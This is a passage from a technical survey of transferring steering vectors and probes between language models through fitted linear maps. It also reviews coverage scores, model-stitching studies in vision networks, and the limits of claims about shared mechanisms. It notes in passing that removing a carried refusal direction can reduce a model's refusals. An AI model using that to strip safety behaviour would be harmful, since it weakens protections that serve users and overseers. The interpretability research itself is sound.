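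The control shows that the saving depends on the direction, but steering may also remove necessary checks. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in all four Qwen3 models tested, including the 1.7B model itself.

### Win rates and recovery

Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Pinto (2026) reports in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, against 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between transferred and native vectors isn't significant (p = 0.14). The test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 1.5 points in favour of native vectors to 7.5 points in favour of transferred ones. Armstrong and colleagues add that in Agarwal's study transfer succeeded for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7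 billion parameters but worked less well in smaller ones.

A win rate measures how often steering has the desired effect, while recovery measures how much of the native effect a carried vector reproduces. Suppose a carried vector makes nine out of ten replies happier by 0.1 points, and the native vector makes eight out of ten happier by 3 points. The carried vector has the higher win rate, 90% against 80%. But its average effect is 0.09 points, compared with 2.4 for the native vector, so its recovery is about 0.04.

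Agarwal's win rates therefore can't be compared with Sadeghi and Becker's recoveries. Treating Agarwal's baseline as zero wouldn't give a useful recovery either. The carried vectors are 5.3 points above the baseline and the native vectors only 2.3, so the recovery would be 5.3/2.3, or about 2.3, which is unstable because the denominator is so small.

Agarwal also used the best positive strength for each pair, which can raise a win rate by chance. If a useless vector has a true win rate of 50% and is tested on 100 prompts at each of four strengths, the best of the four results will average about 55%, assuming they vary independently. A control direction should get the same number of attempts as the carried vector.

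### Matching the steering strength

Recovery also depends on steering strength. Suppose a native vector produces the desired behaviour in 50% of replies at strength 2 and in 94% at strength 8, while a carried vector produces it in 20% and 80%. If the behaviour never occurs without steering, recovery for the same two vectors is 0.4 at strength 2 and 0.85 at strength 8.

Pinto found this problem when comparing a steering vector's effect in ordinary chats with its effect in tasks where the model works as an agent with tools. For each model, Pinto divided the effect in agent tasks by the effect in chats. In all five cases with usable data, the ratio was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. For one behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 0.84 to 10.05. Pinto did not transfer vectors between models, but recovery is also a ratio of two effects, so it has the same problem.

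To match steering strengths, Armstrong and colleagues use the level at which each target model's native direction works, while Sadeghi and Becker require equal side effects on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker point out that two vectors that meet this requirement may still disrupt the task to different degrees.

Pinto recommends testing many strengths and finding the one at which each vector reaches half its full effect. In the invented example, this might show that the carried vector needs twice the strength of the native one, which is more informative than a recovery of 0.4 or 0.85. But the method requires coherent output. For one behaviour in OLMo-2-7B, the fitted curves suggested that agent tasks needed a much higher strength than chats, while the strengths at which the measured effects first reached one half suggested that agent tasks needed a lower strength. The model's output had become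 incoherent at high strengths, so Pinto excluded the case from the main conclusions.

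## How the text used to fit a map limits what it can carry

A fitted map is accurate only for directions along which the activations vary on its training text. If nearly all the text is in English, the activations hardly vary along the direction for Greek, so a regression can't learn which direction in the target model corresponds to it. This may be why Chen and colleagues' Greek steering vector failed when they carried it through a map fitted on mostly English web pages. In November 2026, Armstrong and colleagues measured how much the fitting text matters by carrying the same tools through maps fitted on different texts.

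### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

The study covers all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which come from five families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. The first tool is a refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. The researchers added this direction to the target model's activations and counted how many of 64 new harmless prompts the model refused.

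The second tool, which the same group introduced in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), picks answers to multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtract the average activation of the wrong answers from the activation of the right one, and they average these differences to get a direction. On a new question, they choose the answer whose activation lies furthest along that direction. In Gemma-2-27B, this method got 89% of ARC-Challenge questions (school science) right, compared with 64% for choosing the answer the model rates most probable. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 85% and 47%. The earlier paper found that different kinds of correctness have separate directions, so each dataset has its own.

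The third tool is a sentiment probe made from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

The researchers fitted all the main maps by ridge regression on unlabeled prompts. The general map uses 5,400 questions from nine sources, including law, programming and mathematics. Another map adds task prompts, which are similar to the texts the tool operates on. These are 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, the possible answers to 200 questions from each dataset for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. A third map uses only 600 mathematics problems. The researchers ran the main experiments with five random seeds, drawing new prompts and control directions for each.

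### Recovery with different fitting texts

The table shows average recovery for refusal and correctness. For sentiment, it shows how many percentage points the carried probe's accuracy is above or below the native probe's 89.5%, because recovery is unstable for the few models whose own probe is poor.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 |
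| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 |

When the fitting text included task prompts, the transferred tools worked about as well as the target model's own, except on ARC. In one published example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while steering it with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama listed the jobs as usual when the map was fitted on general text alone. After task prompts were added to the fitting text, it replied that it couldn't help, as it did under its own refusal direction.

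The 102% recovery applies to one steering strength per target. Over the full range of strengths, the carried directions recovered 95% of the native effect, so the 102% figure doesn't mean that they are better than native ones.

Even the mathematics map carried part of the ARC direction, despite its negative recovery. Zero recovery on ARC means doing as well as the model's own probabilities, which is much better than guessing. For Gemma-2-27B, guessing among four answers would give a recovery of (25 − 64) / (89 − 64), or −156%. Random directions averaged about −150% over all the targets.

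A more flexible nonlinear map fitted on the same general questions also recovered 54% of refusal steering, so the general map's poor results don't come from its being linear. Once the fitting text included task prompts, the relationship between the two models mattered little. Refusal recovery was 102% both within and across families, and Llama-3.2-1B's direction reached 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, although Agarwal found that steering transfers less well in small models. Control directions recovered at most 1%. Removing a carried direction from the target's activations could also reduce refusals.

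### How many task prompts a map needs

Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the general questions was enough to raise average recovery for refusal from 54% to 102%. With them, 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%, and the weakest recovered 44%. Llama-3.2-1B was the target in six of the eight weakest runs. Its own refusal direction has one of the smallest effects, so small differences change its recovery a lot.

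Such a small number is less surprising because the 32 prompts include both harmful and harmless instructions. The regression is fit to each model's activations on both kinds, and the refusal direction is just the difference between the average activations for the two kinds. The same prompts would be enough to build a refusal direction directly in the target model.

Correctness improved more gradually. Recovery on ARC rose from 16% with no task prompts to 43% with the answers to 10 questions per dataset, 65% with 25 and 88% with 200. The general text already contained 600 ARC questions, but without answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, and activations on questions alone vary little along it. The text used to fit the map therefore has to match the task in form as well as subject.

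### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a short proof. Suppose that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, *y* = *Tx* + *t*, plus noise that averages to zero whatever the source activation is. The correct counterpart of a source direction *v* is then *Tv*. If *X* holds the centred source activations of the fitting text, ridge regression gives on average

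*Wv* = *TSv*, where *S* = *X*ᵀ*X* (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹.

The map therefore converts *Sv* instead of *v*. *S* acts separately along each axis on which the source activations vary independently. It multiplies the part of *v* along that axis by *s* / (*s* + λ), where *s* is the scatter, or the sum of the activations' squared distances from their average along the axis. *S* keeps nearly all of that part when the scatter is large and none of it when the scatter is zero. The same shrinkage halved the length of the formality direction in the earlier ridge example.

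The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that remains:

*c* = ‖*Sv*‖ / ‖*v*‖.

Suppose the two models have identical activations, so *T* is the identity matrix, and the ridge penalty λ is 1. We want to carry the direction (1, 1). If activations on the fitting text have a scatter of 99 along the first axis and 0 along the second, the map keeps 99/100 of the first coordinate and none of the second, which rescaling can't restore. The carried direction is (0.99, 0), which is 45 degrees from the original, and its coverage is 0.99/√2, or 0.70.

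Now suppose we add some texts that vary along the second axis, raising its scatter to 9. The map then keeps 9/10 of the second coordinate, so the carried direction is (0.99, 0.9). The error falls below 3 degrees and coverage rises to 0.95, even though the second axis still has only a small fraction of the first axis's scatter. This illustrates how a few task prompts can fix a map fitted mainly on other text.

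For the general case, the proof gives an upper limit on the angle θ between the average carried and native directions:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²), where κ = ‖*T*‖‖*v*‖ / ‖*Tv*‖.

Here ‖*T*‖ is the largest factor by which *T* stretches any direction, so κ is large if the target represents the tool's direction weakly compared with others. In the example κ is 1, and the limits are about 46 degrees before the extra texts and 19 degrees after. The second limit is far above the true error because most of the remaining loss shortens the direction without rotating it. If κ were 10, the formula would not rule out any angle unless coverage exceeded 0.995.

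High coverage therefore guarantees a small error only when κ is also small, and the error can be small even when coverage is low. If the scatter in the example were 1 along both axes, the carried direction would be (0.5, 0.5). Coverage would be 0.5, but the direction would be exactly right after rescaling.

The proof also assumes that one linear relation holds for both the fitting text and the tool's own prompts. Armstrong and colleagues found some support for this on the general questions. At middle depth, the nonlinear map explained only about 5 percentage points more variance than the linear one, and separate linear maps for small groups of similar prompts predicted no better than a single map. But a linear map left about half the variance unexplained. The proof treats this remainder as noise with the same average for harmful and harmless prompts. If the source's activations can't predict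 part of the target's refusal direction, a carried direction will lack that part even with full coverage.

### How well coverage predicts recovery

Researchers can compute the coverage score without labels from the target, so they can check a map before using it. Across more than 16,000 combinations of model pair, map and seed, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and the two correctness datasets, but only 0.45 for sentiment. Average recovery was 99% for refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% for those with coverage below 0.8.

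The coverage threshold for refusal doesn't apply to other tools. With the general map, the refusal direction had an average coverage of 0.88 and a recovery of 54%, while the TruthfulQA direction had a lower coverage of 0.64 but a higher recovery of 77%. A researcher with a new tool would have to find out how much coverage is enough for it.

Coverage usually doesn't help in choosing a pair of models either. With the general map, the correlation between coverage and refusal recovery across pairs was −0.05. This makes sense because coverage depends almost entirely on the source model and the fitting text, while recovery varied mainly with the target, from an average of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. Similarly, among Sadeghi and Becker's six truthfulness transfers, the two into Gemma had the maps that fit the concept texts best, explaining 25% and 26% of the variance, but the lowest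 steering recovery.

ARC with task prompts was an exception, with a correlation of 0.71 across pairs. Recovery ranged from −25% to 89% for the two smallest source models and was at least 86% for every larger one. In those two models, the correctness direction scored about as well as, or slightly worse than, the models' own probabilities on ARC, so the maps had little of value to carry.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a different test for choosing among source models for a given target. They put converted activations from each source into the target on ordinary prompts and measure how much the target's next-token predictions change. Choosing the source that changed the predictions least raised refusal recovery with the general map from 54% to 67%. Picking the best source in hindsight each time would have given 80%. Adding 32 task prompts to the fitting text helps much more, so the test is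 mainly useful when a researcher doesn't know which texts to add.

### Maps that fail in a new domain

Coverage may also explain an earlier result that seemed to count against shared representations. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, the same group fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on 200 questions from one dataset and tested them on another. They measured fit by *R*², the share of variance explained, which is negative if the predictions are worse than always giving the average activation of the test prompts. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average *R*² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Maps fitted on GSM8K averaged 0.26 on new GSM8K problems and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that different kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of activation space.

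Their later study repeated the test with nine sources of text. At middle depth, maps fitted on one source averaged 0.48 on new prompts from that source and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine sources averaged 0.47, so one map can fit them all, and the failures disappear when the fitting text includes the test domain. Fitting on many other domains isn't enough, since maps fitted on eight sources averaged −0.62 on the ninth.

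These results are compatible with mathematics and factual questions varying along perpendicular directions. If they do, one matrix can convert both, but a regression on factual questions alone can't learn the mathematical part. The combined map does need more data. Its *R*² fell to 0.27 when it was fitted on only 600 prompts in total, as many as each single-source map.

A strongly negative *R*² does not show that converted activations point the wrong way, although the earlier paper suggests this for its worst case. Suppose a map gives every mathematics problem the same activation, one that is two standard deviations from the problems' true average. *R*² would then be −4, even though the map's only faults are lacking information about mathematics and getting the average wrong. In the later study, maps fitted on shuffled pairs of prompts, which contain no information about individual prompts,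 scored −1.44. Wrong averages could therefore account for much of the −1.94.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows the same limit for probes. A sentiment probe carried through a map from a 7B to a 3B Qwen model, fitted only on film reviews, reached an AUROC of 0.966. Through the same map, a probe for toxic text reached only 0.596, and one for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training) reached 0.523, little better than guessing. The paper gives essentially the same explanation, that film reviews don't activate the directions the other two probes use.

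Gorbett and Jana reached a more optimistic conclusion with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They fitted a map between two models on Wikipedia and film reviews, then used it to convert one model's vectors for a classifier trained on the other's. The classifier identified news topics with 71% to 86% accuracy on the converted vectors, compared with 92% to 93% on vectors from the model it was trained on. They infer that the relation between two models' final layers is largely independent of the task.

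The other datasets fit this less well. On identifying what kind of answer a question asks for, the general map had an accuracy of 58% to 66%, compared with 95% to 97%. Adding 128 questions from the task raised accuracy to between 81% and 87%. The general map may do worse on this task because Wikipedia has plenty of text about the news topics but few questions. The results are consistent with partial coverage being enough for one task and too little for another.

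### When carrying a tool beats building it in the target

A researcher who can run the target model on task prompts might not need to carry anything over from the source model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore built tools in the target from the same prompts they added to the map's fitting text. They used mean differences when they had labels, and otherwise the axis along which the activations vary most. The table shows recovery, except for sentiment, where it shows the difference from the native probe's accuracy in percentage points.

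| Tool and number of examples | Carried | Built without labels | Built with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 per class | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

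Transferring the refusal direction to another model saves no work, because someone who has already sorted 32 prompts into harmful and harmless can subtract one group's average activations from the other's in the target model and get almost the same result. Armstrong and colleagues value this transfer mainly as evidence that the models share a mechanism.

For ARC and sentiment, carrying a direction over from another model works clearly better than building one without labels, because in both cases the axis of greatest variation has little to do with the concept. But a few labels remove most of the advantage. A direction built from 25 labelled ARC questions recovers 86%, nearly as much as one carried over using the answers to 200 unlabelled questions. For sentiment, the carried probe is 9 points more accurate than the built one when both methods use 10 reviews, but about a point less accurate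 when both use 25.

The comparison also leaves out the easier option of building the native tool directly. The labels for these tools describe the texts, so they apply whichever model is used. Anyone who still has the 50 questions or 100 reviews used to build the source tool can run the target model on them. Carrying these tools over is useful if someone has published the direction without the labelled examples.

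Carrying a direction from one model to another could save more work when the labels depend on the model. To find a direction for not knowing an answer, Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer 4,000 questions six times to learn which it could answer. The models agreed only moderately about which questions those were, so labels from one model would be partly wrong for another. Carried probes still kept 89% to 96% of the native probes' performance above chance, though the maps were fitted only on Wikipedia text. Carried steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of the native effect on uncertain errors.

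Transferring sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would save the most work, since training and labelling one takes far more effort than subtracting two averages to find a direction. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features, or circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a task together. Puri and colleagues transferred labelled SAE features using maps fitted on general text. A researcher knows which prompts to add to the fitting text for a single refusal direction, but there is no similarly short list of prompts for a dictionary of 16,000 features. A feature that is active only on rare text may have low coverage even in a large general corpus.

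## Why a stitched network can work although the two models differ

In experiments on image classifiers, a simple map has let the late layers of one network finish a computation that another network began, even when the two networks respond to entirely different properties of an image. Such maps have also worked with random numbers in place of the source network. Researchers often treat a successful map as evidence that two networks represent the input in much the same way. How much these experiments weaken that evidence for language models depends largely on how researchers fitted the map.

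### The case for the inference

Bansal and colleagues argue that the map joining two networks must be simple, such as a single linear layer, so that it converts what the source network has computed without computing much itself. With such a simple map, two networks with very different internals should fail to work together.

They also tested the prediction that, if good networks all learn versions of the same representation, early layers from a better network should improve a worse one. Joining the early layers of a classifier trained on 25,000 pictures to the late layers of one trained on 10,000 did improve the weaker classifier. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. The prediction could have failed, because more training might have produced complex features, such as one for furry ears, that the weaker network's late layers could not use.

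Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching also has the advantage of ignoring irrelevant differences. If we append 1,000 random numbers to every activation, the network's kernel changes, so a measure that compares kernels will give a lower similarity score. A stitching map can discard the extra numbers. However, stitching ignores any difference that doesn't affect the task, which may include whether a network recognises objects by shape or by colour.

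### Colours, digits and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with handwritten digits. They trained one network to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so that only shape was useful, and another to recognise colours on plain squares. They then used a map to join the colour network's early layers to the shape network's late layers, and trained the map on images in which every digit had its own background colour. The stitched network was more accurate on these images than the shape network alone.

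The colour network's early layers might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested another map on plain coloured squares, with a target network trained on greyscale digits. Wherever they joined the networks, the stitched network labelled 100% of the squares with the digit assigned to their colour, compared with the target network's 99% accuracy on its own digits. The squares contained no digits, so shared information about digits can't explain the success.

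They also replaced the source network with random numbers. For each class they drew one random vector and used thousands of noisy copies of it as source activations. This worked for digits, and they then tried it with a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at six joins, from the earliest to the one just before the final classifier.

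| Source → target | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Last | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 5 | 4 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15 | 19 | 25 | 46 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 11 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 49 | 76 |

In the second row, the target had learned to recognise ten kinds of birdsong, and the map had to match ten classes of photographs to them. Stylized ImageNet alters the textures in its images, which forces a network to rely more on shape.

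Success at the last join is weak evidence because only the target's final classifier, a single linear layer, comes after it. A linear map followed by a linear layer is equivalent to one linear layer, so training the map there amounts to training a new classifier on the source network's activations, with almost no contribution from the target. The birdsong network exceeded its own accuracy only at this join. The random clusters are stronger evidence because they reached 97% at the third join, where several of the target's blocks still had to process them.

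Smith and colleagues suggest that these joins work because the source activations form a separate cluster for each class. The map only has to move each cluster to a place where the target's late layers give the right label. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to the random clusters to make them harder to separate, which supports this explanation.

They also joined a digit network to itself and trained the map to shift every label by one, so that the network classified a picture of a 7 as an 8. This worked too, especially at later joins. A successful join therefore doesn't show that the two activations represent the same thing, because the network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart.

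A failed join is also hard to interpret. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet reached 49% accuracy when joined to the ImageNet network, but its own accuracy on the same altered images was 56%. The low score may reflect a weak source network or a hard task rather than incompatible representations.

### How training on the right answer goes wrong

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined the blocks of 16 small image classifiers in every combination. They expected each layer to match only one or two layers of another network, but activations from a late layer worked at almost any earlier layer of the target, with accuracy near 90%. This could mean that late layers keep more of the information in the image than researchers had assumed, or that the map was "hacking" the target by producing unnatural activations that happened to give the right answer. Their check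 of the second explanation was inconclusive.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to fit a stitching map. Task-loss matching trains the map to make the stitched network's output correct, while direct matching trains it to reproduce the target network's activations. All the stitching results above come from task-loss matching.

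A small invented example shows how task-loss matching can produce unnatural activations. Suppose the source network records only the background colour of a picture, as 1 for red and −1 for blue. The target network recognises animals by shape, and its activation is (3, 0) for a cat and (−3, 0) for a dog. Its late layers calculate a "cat" score by adding ten times the second number to the first. Because the second number is always zero in normal use, its large weight has never mattered. We now train a map on pictures in which every cat has a red background and every dog a blue one:

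1. The map starts by converting every activation to (0, 0), so all the scores are zero.
2. Training adjusts the map in the direction that improves the scores fastest. A change in the second number has ten times as much effect as a change in the first, so the second number also grows ten times as fast.
3. After some training, the map converts red to (0.1, 1) and blue to (−0.1, −1).
4. The scores are now 10.1 and −10.1, compared with 3 and −3 in the original target network. The stitched network is always right, and more confident than the target, but it uses activations that the target never produces.

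Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, looked for such activations in ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten vision transformers that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the activations of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from those of unrelated images. After task-loss matching, the detectors could separate the converted activations from the target's normal ones for most pairs of layers, often perfectly. Yet the stitched networks were usually almost as accurate as the originals. In some cases the activations became abnormal even when the map joined a layer to itself and started as the identity, which leaves activations unchanged.

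Another test was whether each method could identify matching layers. A layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
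| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance from target activations | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

In about three quarters of cases in the transformers, task-loss matching rated another layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. This figure overstates the problem because many joins score close to 100% of the target's accuracy, so a tiny difference can decide which layer ranks first. But the test does show that the method barely distinguishes between layers, and the abnormal activations are a problem regardless of the ranking.

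### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which produced normal activations whenever the stitched network worked well. In the example, it would convert red to (3, 0) and blue to (−3, 0), as in the original target.

Direct matching has the opposite weakness. It can make compatible networks look incompatible because it treats errors of equal size alike, even if the target's late layers are much more sensitive to some of them. In the example, an error of −0.3 in the second number would reduce the cat's score from 3 to 0. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching did much worse than task-loss matching and failed completely at several layers, although both methods used the same kind of linear map.

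In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that errors can also grow after the join. They worked with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large vision models with 24 layers each. A map fitted at an early layer left only a tiny error there, but the target's final activations were much further from their normal values. They therefore trained the map to match the target's final activations instead. This increased accuracy on a classification task from 49.4% to 51.4% for a join from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2.

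Training the same map directly on the correct labels gave only 25.1% accuracy. Mai and colleagues think the training signal became too weak as it passed back through so many frozen layers. When they started from the map fitted to final activations and then trained on the labels, accuracy was 51.7%. Task-loss matching can therefore give a poor result even when a good map exists, because training may fail to find it.

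Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a compromise, which they call functional latent alignment. It matches the target's activations at every layer from the join to the one before the output. If *h*ₗ is the target's normal activation at layer *l*, and *ĥ*ₗ is the activation at the same layer of the stitched network, the loss is

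Σₗ *C*ₗ ‖*ĥ*ₗ − *h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖,

where the weights *C*ₗ add up to 1 and are normally equal. Dividing by the length of *h*ₗ prevents layers with large activations from dominating. An error at the join that later layers ignore costs little under this loss, while one that they amplify costs a lot. Unlike task-loss matching, the method doesn't reward the map for reaching the right answer through abnormal activations.

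But none of these methods can separate two cues that always occur together. In the example, direct matching reproduces the target's activations perfectly from a source that has no information about shape, because every red picture in the training data shows a cat. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed this in real networks. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class. Without the pixel, the network did only slightly better than chance. When they joined it to an ordinary network at a late layer, using pictures with the pixel, direct matching, functional latent alignment and task-loss matching all gave high similarity scores.

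### Fitting the map on altered images

To expose such differences, Athanasiadis and colleagues fit the map on images that look the same to the source network but not necessarily to the target:

1. For each training picture, they start with random noise and adjust it until the source's activation at the join is almost the same as for the original picture.
2. They run the target network on the altered image and record its response.
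3. They fit the map to reproduce that response from the source's activation.
4. They test the stitched network on ordinary pictures.

In the cat and dog example, an altered picture of a cat might be just a red square. A square has no animal shape, so the target might produce (0, 0) for it, and would then do the same for a blue square. The map would then convert both colours to (0, 0), and the stitched network could no longer tell cats from dogs. If the source recorded shape instead, the altered image would have to preserve the shape the source uses to recognise a cat, and the target could respond to that shape too.

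In this test, the similarity between the pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance, but it fell less for two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The test doesn't work if the map learns from the correct labels, because the labels stay the same even when the target no longer recognises the altered image.

A low score under this test is still ambiguous, because the altered images can look like noise, and two networks that use the same cues on photographs may respond differently to noise. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their input scored as more similar to each other than ordinary networks did. This fits the idea that ordinary networks differ from one another in ways that only unusual images reveal. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check their method against.

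### Which objections apply to language models

The problem of abnormal activations mostly does not apply to the language-model maps described earlier. Chen and colleagues fitted theirs by squared error, as did the researchers who used ridge regression or Procrustes. This is direct matching, so the maps could not have learned to exploit quirks in the target's late layers. If such a map gives a stitched model a low loss, the source's activations must linearly predict much of what the target uses.

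Cues that occur together are a problem for maps between language models too. If every formal text in the fitting data is a legal contract, a map would predict the target model's formality direction even from a source model that represents legal topics but not formality. A large general corpus separates many such pairs of cues, because it also contains formal letters and informal discussions of law. A few dozen harmful and harmless prompts separate far fewer. Researchers could test a map on texts written to separate two cues, such as a contract in casual language, although they can't adjust text gradually as they can the pixels of an image.

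Language modelling is a more demanding test than sorting pictures into ten classes. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if the target's late layers make the best possible use of their input, a perfect join shows that the source has all the information about the task that the target has, but shows nothing about information irrelevant to the task. They also prove that two representations with the same information about a detailed task have the same information about any simpler version of it. The reverse does not hold, since two networks that both separate cats from dogs may differ on breeds. Predicting the next token requires a model to distinguish tens of thousands of possibilities in many contexts, so ten well-separated clusters would not be enough.

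A stitched model may add almost no average loss and still fail to carry a rare feature that a researcher cares about. If the source model lacks a feature that matters for one token in 10,000, and this raises the loss on that token by 3, the average loss rises by only 0.0003.

Almudévar and Ortega also show why researchers should test joins in both directions, as Chen and colleagues did. A perfect join from model A to model B is possible if A has all of B's task information and more, so it doesn't show that the two models have the same task information.

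Where the models are joined matters in language models too. Gorbett and Jana joined models successfully at the final activations, but given Roeder's theorem, this is weak evidence about the earlier layers.

A high loss after joining two language models in the middle is not strong evidence that they differ, because small errors from direct matching can grow in the later layers. This may explain part of the added loss in Chen's Gemma pair. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two networks are incompatible, because if it fails, it does so despite being free to use abnormal activations. But the DINOv2 and SigLIP2 results show that researchers would first have to check that the training itself had not failed.

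*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper limit on a stitched model's error from how well the two models' kernels agree. Models with similar representations should therefore be easy to stitch. Theory gives less support for the reverse inference, and successful stitching does not prove that the representations are similar.

Nearly all the experiments for and against the inference used vision networks, many of them small and trained on ten classes. Balogh and Jelasity say they do not know how much their findings depend on the complexity of the task and the model. Their results for vision transformers also suggest caution about direct matching in language models, which are transformers too. Direct matching, judged by the accuracy of the stitched network, found the corresponding layer of another vision transformer only 12% of the time, little better than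 the 8% expected from guessing.

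## From a transferred direction to a claim about shared mechanisms

If a refusal direction from one model makes another model refuse, that is good evidence that both models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but poor evidence that they decide what to refuse by the same steps.

### Five claims of increasing strength

A researcher whose carried direction works in the target model could make any of these claims:

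1. Both models encode the concept linearly.
2. One map aligns the two encodings.
3. The later layers of both models respond alike to a push along the direction.
4. The earlier layers of both models compute the feature in the same way.
5. Both models follow the same algorithm from input to output.

To show that both models encode a feature linearly, a researcher needs a probe that works in each. A probe transferred from the source model is enough for the target, because it reads the target's own activations. A transferred steering vector is weaker evidence, because it can change the target's output even if the target never uses that direction on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a unit, direction or circuit a "hidden pathway" if it is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour once an intervention activates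 it.

We can conclude that one map aligns the two encodings only if it transfers directions it did not learn from the fitting data. Murphy and Brostow's rotation did this for 300 words they had left out of the fit. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, trained only on Wikipedia text, did it for truthfulness and sentiment. Fitting the map on examples of the concept itself makes the test much easier to pass.

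Steering provides evidence about the later layers. But recovery compares a transferred vector with a native one inside the same target model, so it doesn't directly compare the two models' later layers. Comparing them also requires testing the original direction in the source model. If it causes refusals there too, both models' later layers turn the added direction into the same behaviour.

Steering at a middle layer provides no evidence about the earlier layers, because it leaves them unchanged. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced the effect of refusal steering through three models, and for this reason included only connections from the steering layer onward. A transferred probe does depend on the earlier layers, since its input is the activations they produce on ordinary text. But it tests only their result, which two models could reach by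 different steps.

The claim that two models share a whole algorithm needs the most evidence. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a network as matching an algorithm if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, and the corresponding part of the network, changes both outputs in the same way. Two models that share an algorithm should both pass this test at every step, but transferring a direction tests only one step.

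### Two ways to compute AND

A direction can transfer perfectly between models that use different algorithms. For example, two models may receive inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and have to output 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Model A computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). Model B computes *a* − ReLU(*a* − *b*), with a hidden unit computing the subtracted term.

| *a* | *b* | Model A's output | Model B's inner unit | Model B's output |
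|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose each model writes its output along its own direction, and a final layer prints "true" if the value along that direction is above 0.5. A map fitted on the first four rows aligns the two directions exactly. Adding 1 along A's direction makes A print "true" for the inputs 1 and 0, and adding the mapped vector in B has the same effect. Recovery is 1, and a control vector perpendicular to the output direction doesn't change what is printed.

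The algorithms still differ. Model A computes how far the sum exceeds 1, while model B computes the smaller of the two numbers, so at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 (the last row), model A outputs 1 and model B outputs 0.

We can also tell the models apart without an unusual input by intervening on model B's inner unit. If we set that unit to 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0, B's output changes from 0 to 1. Model A has no corresponding unit.

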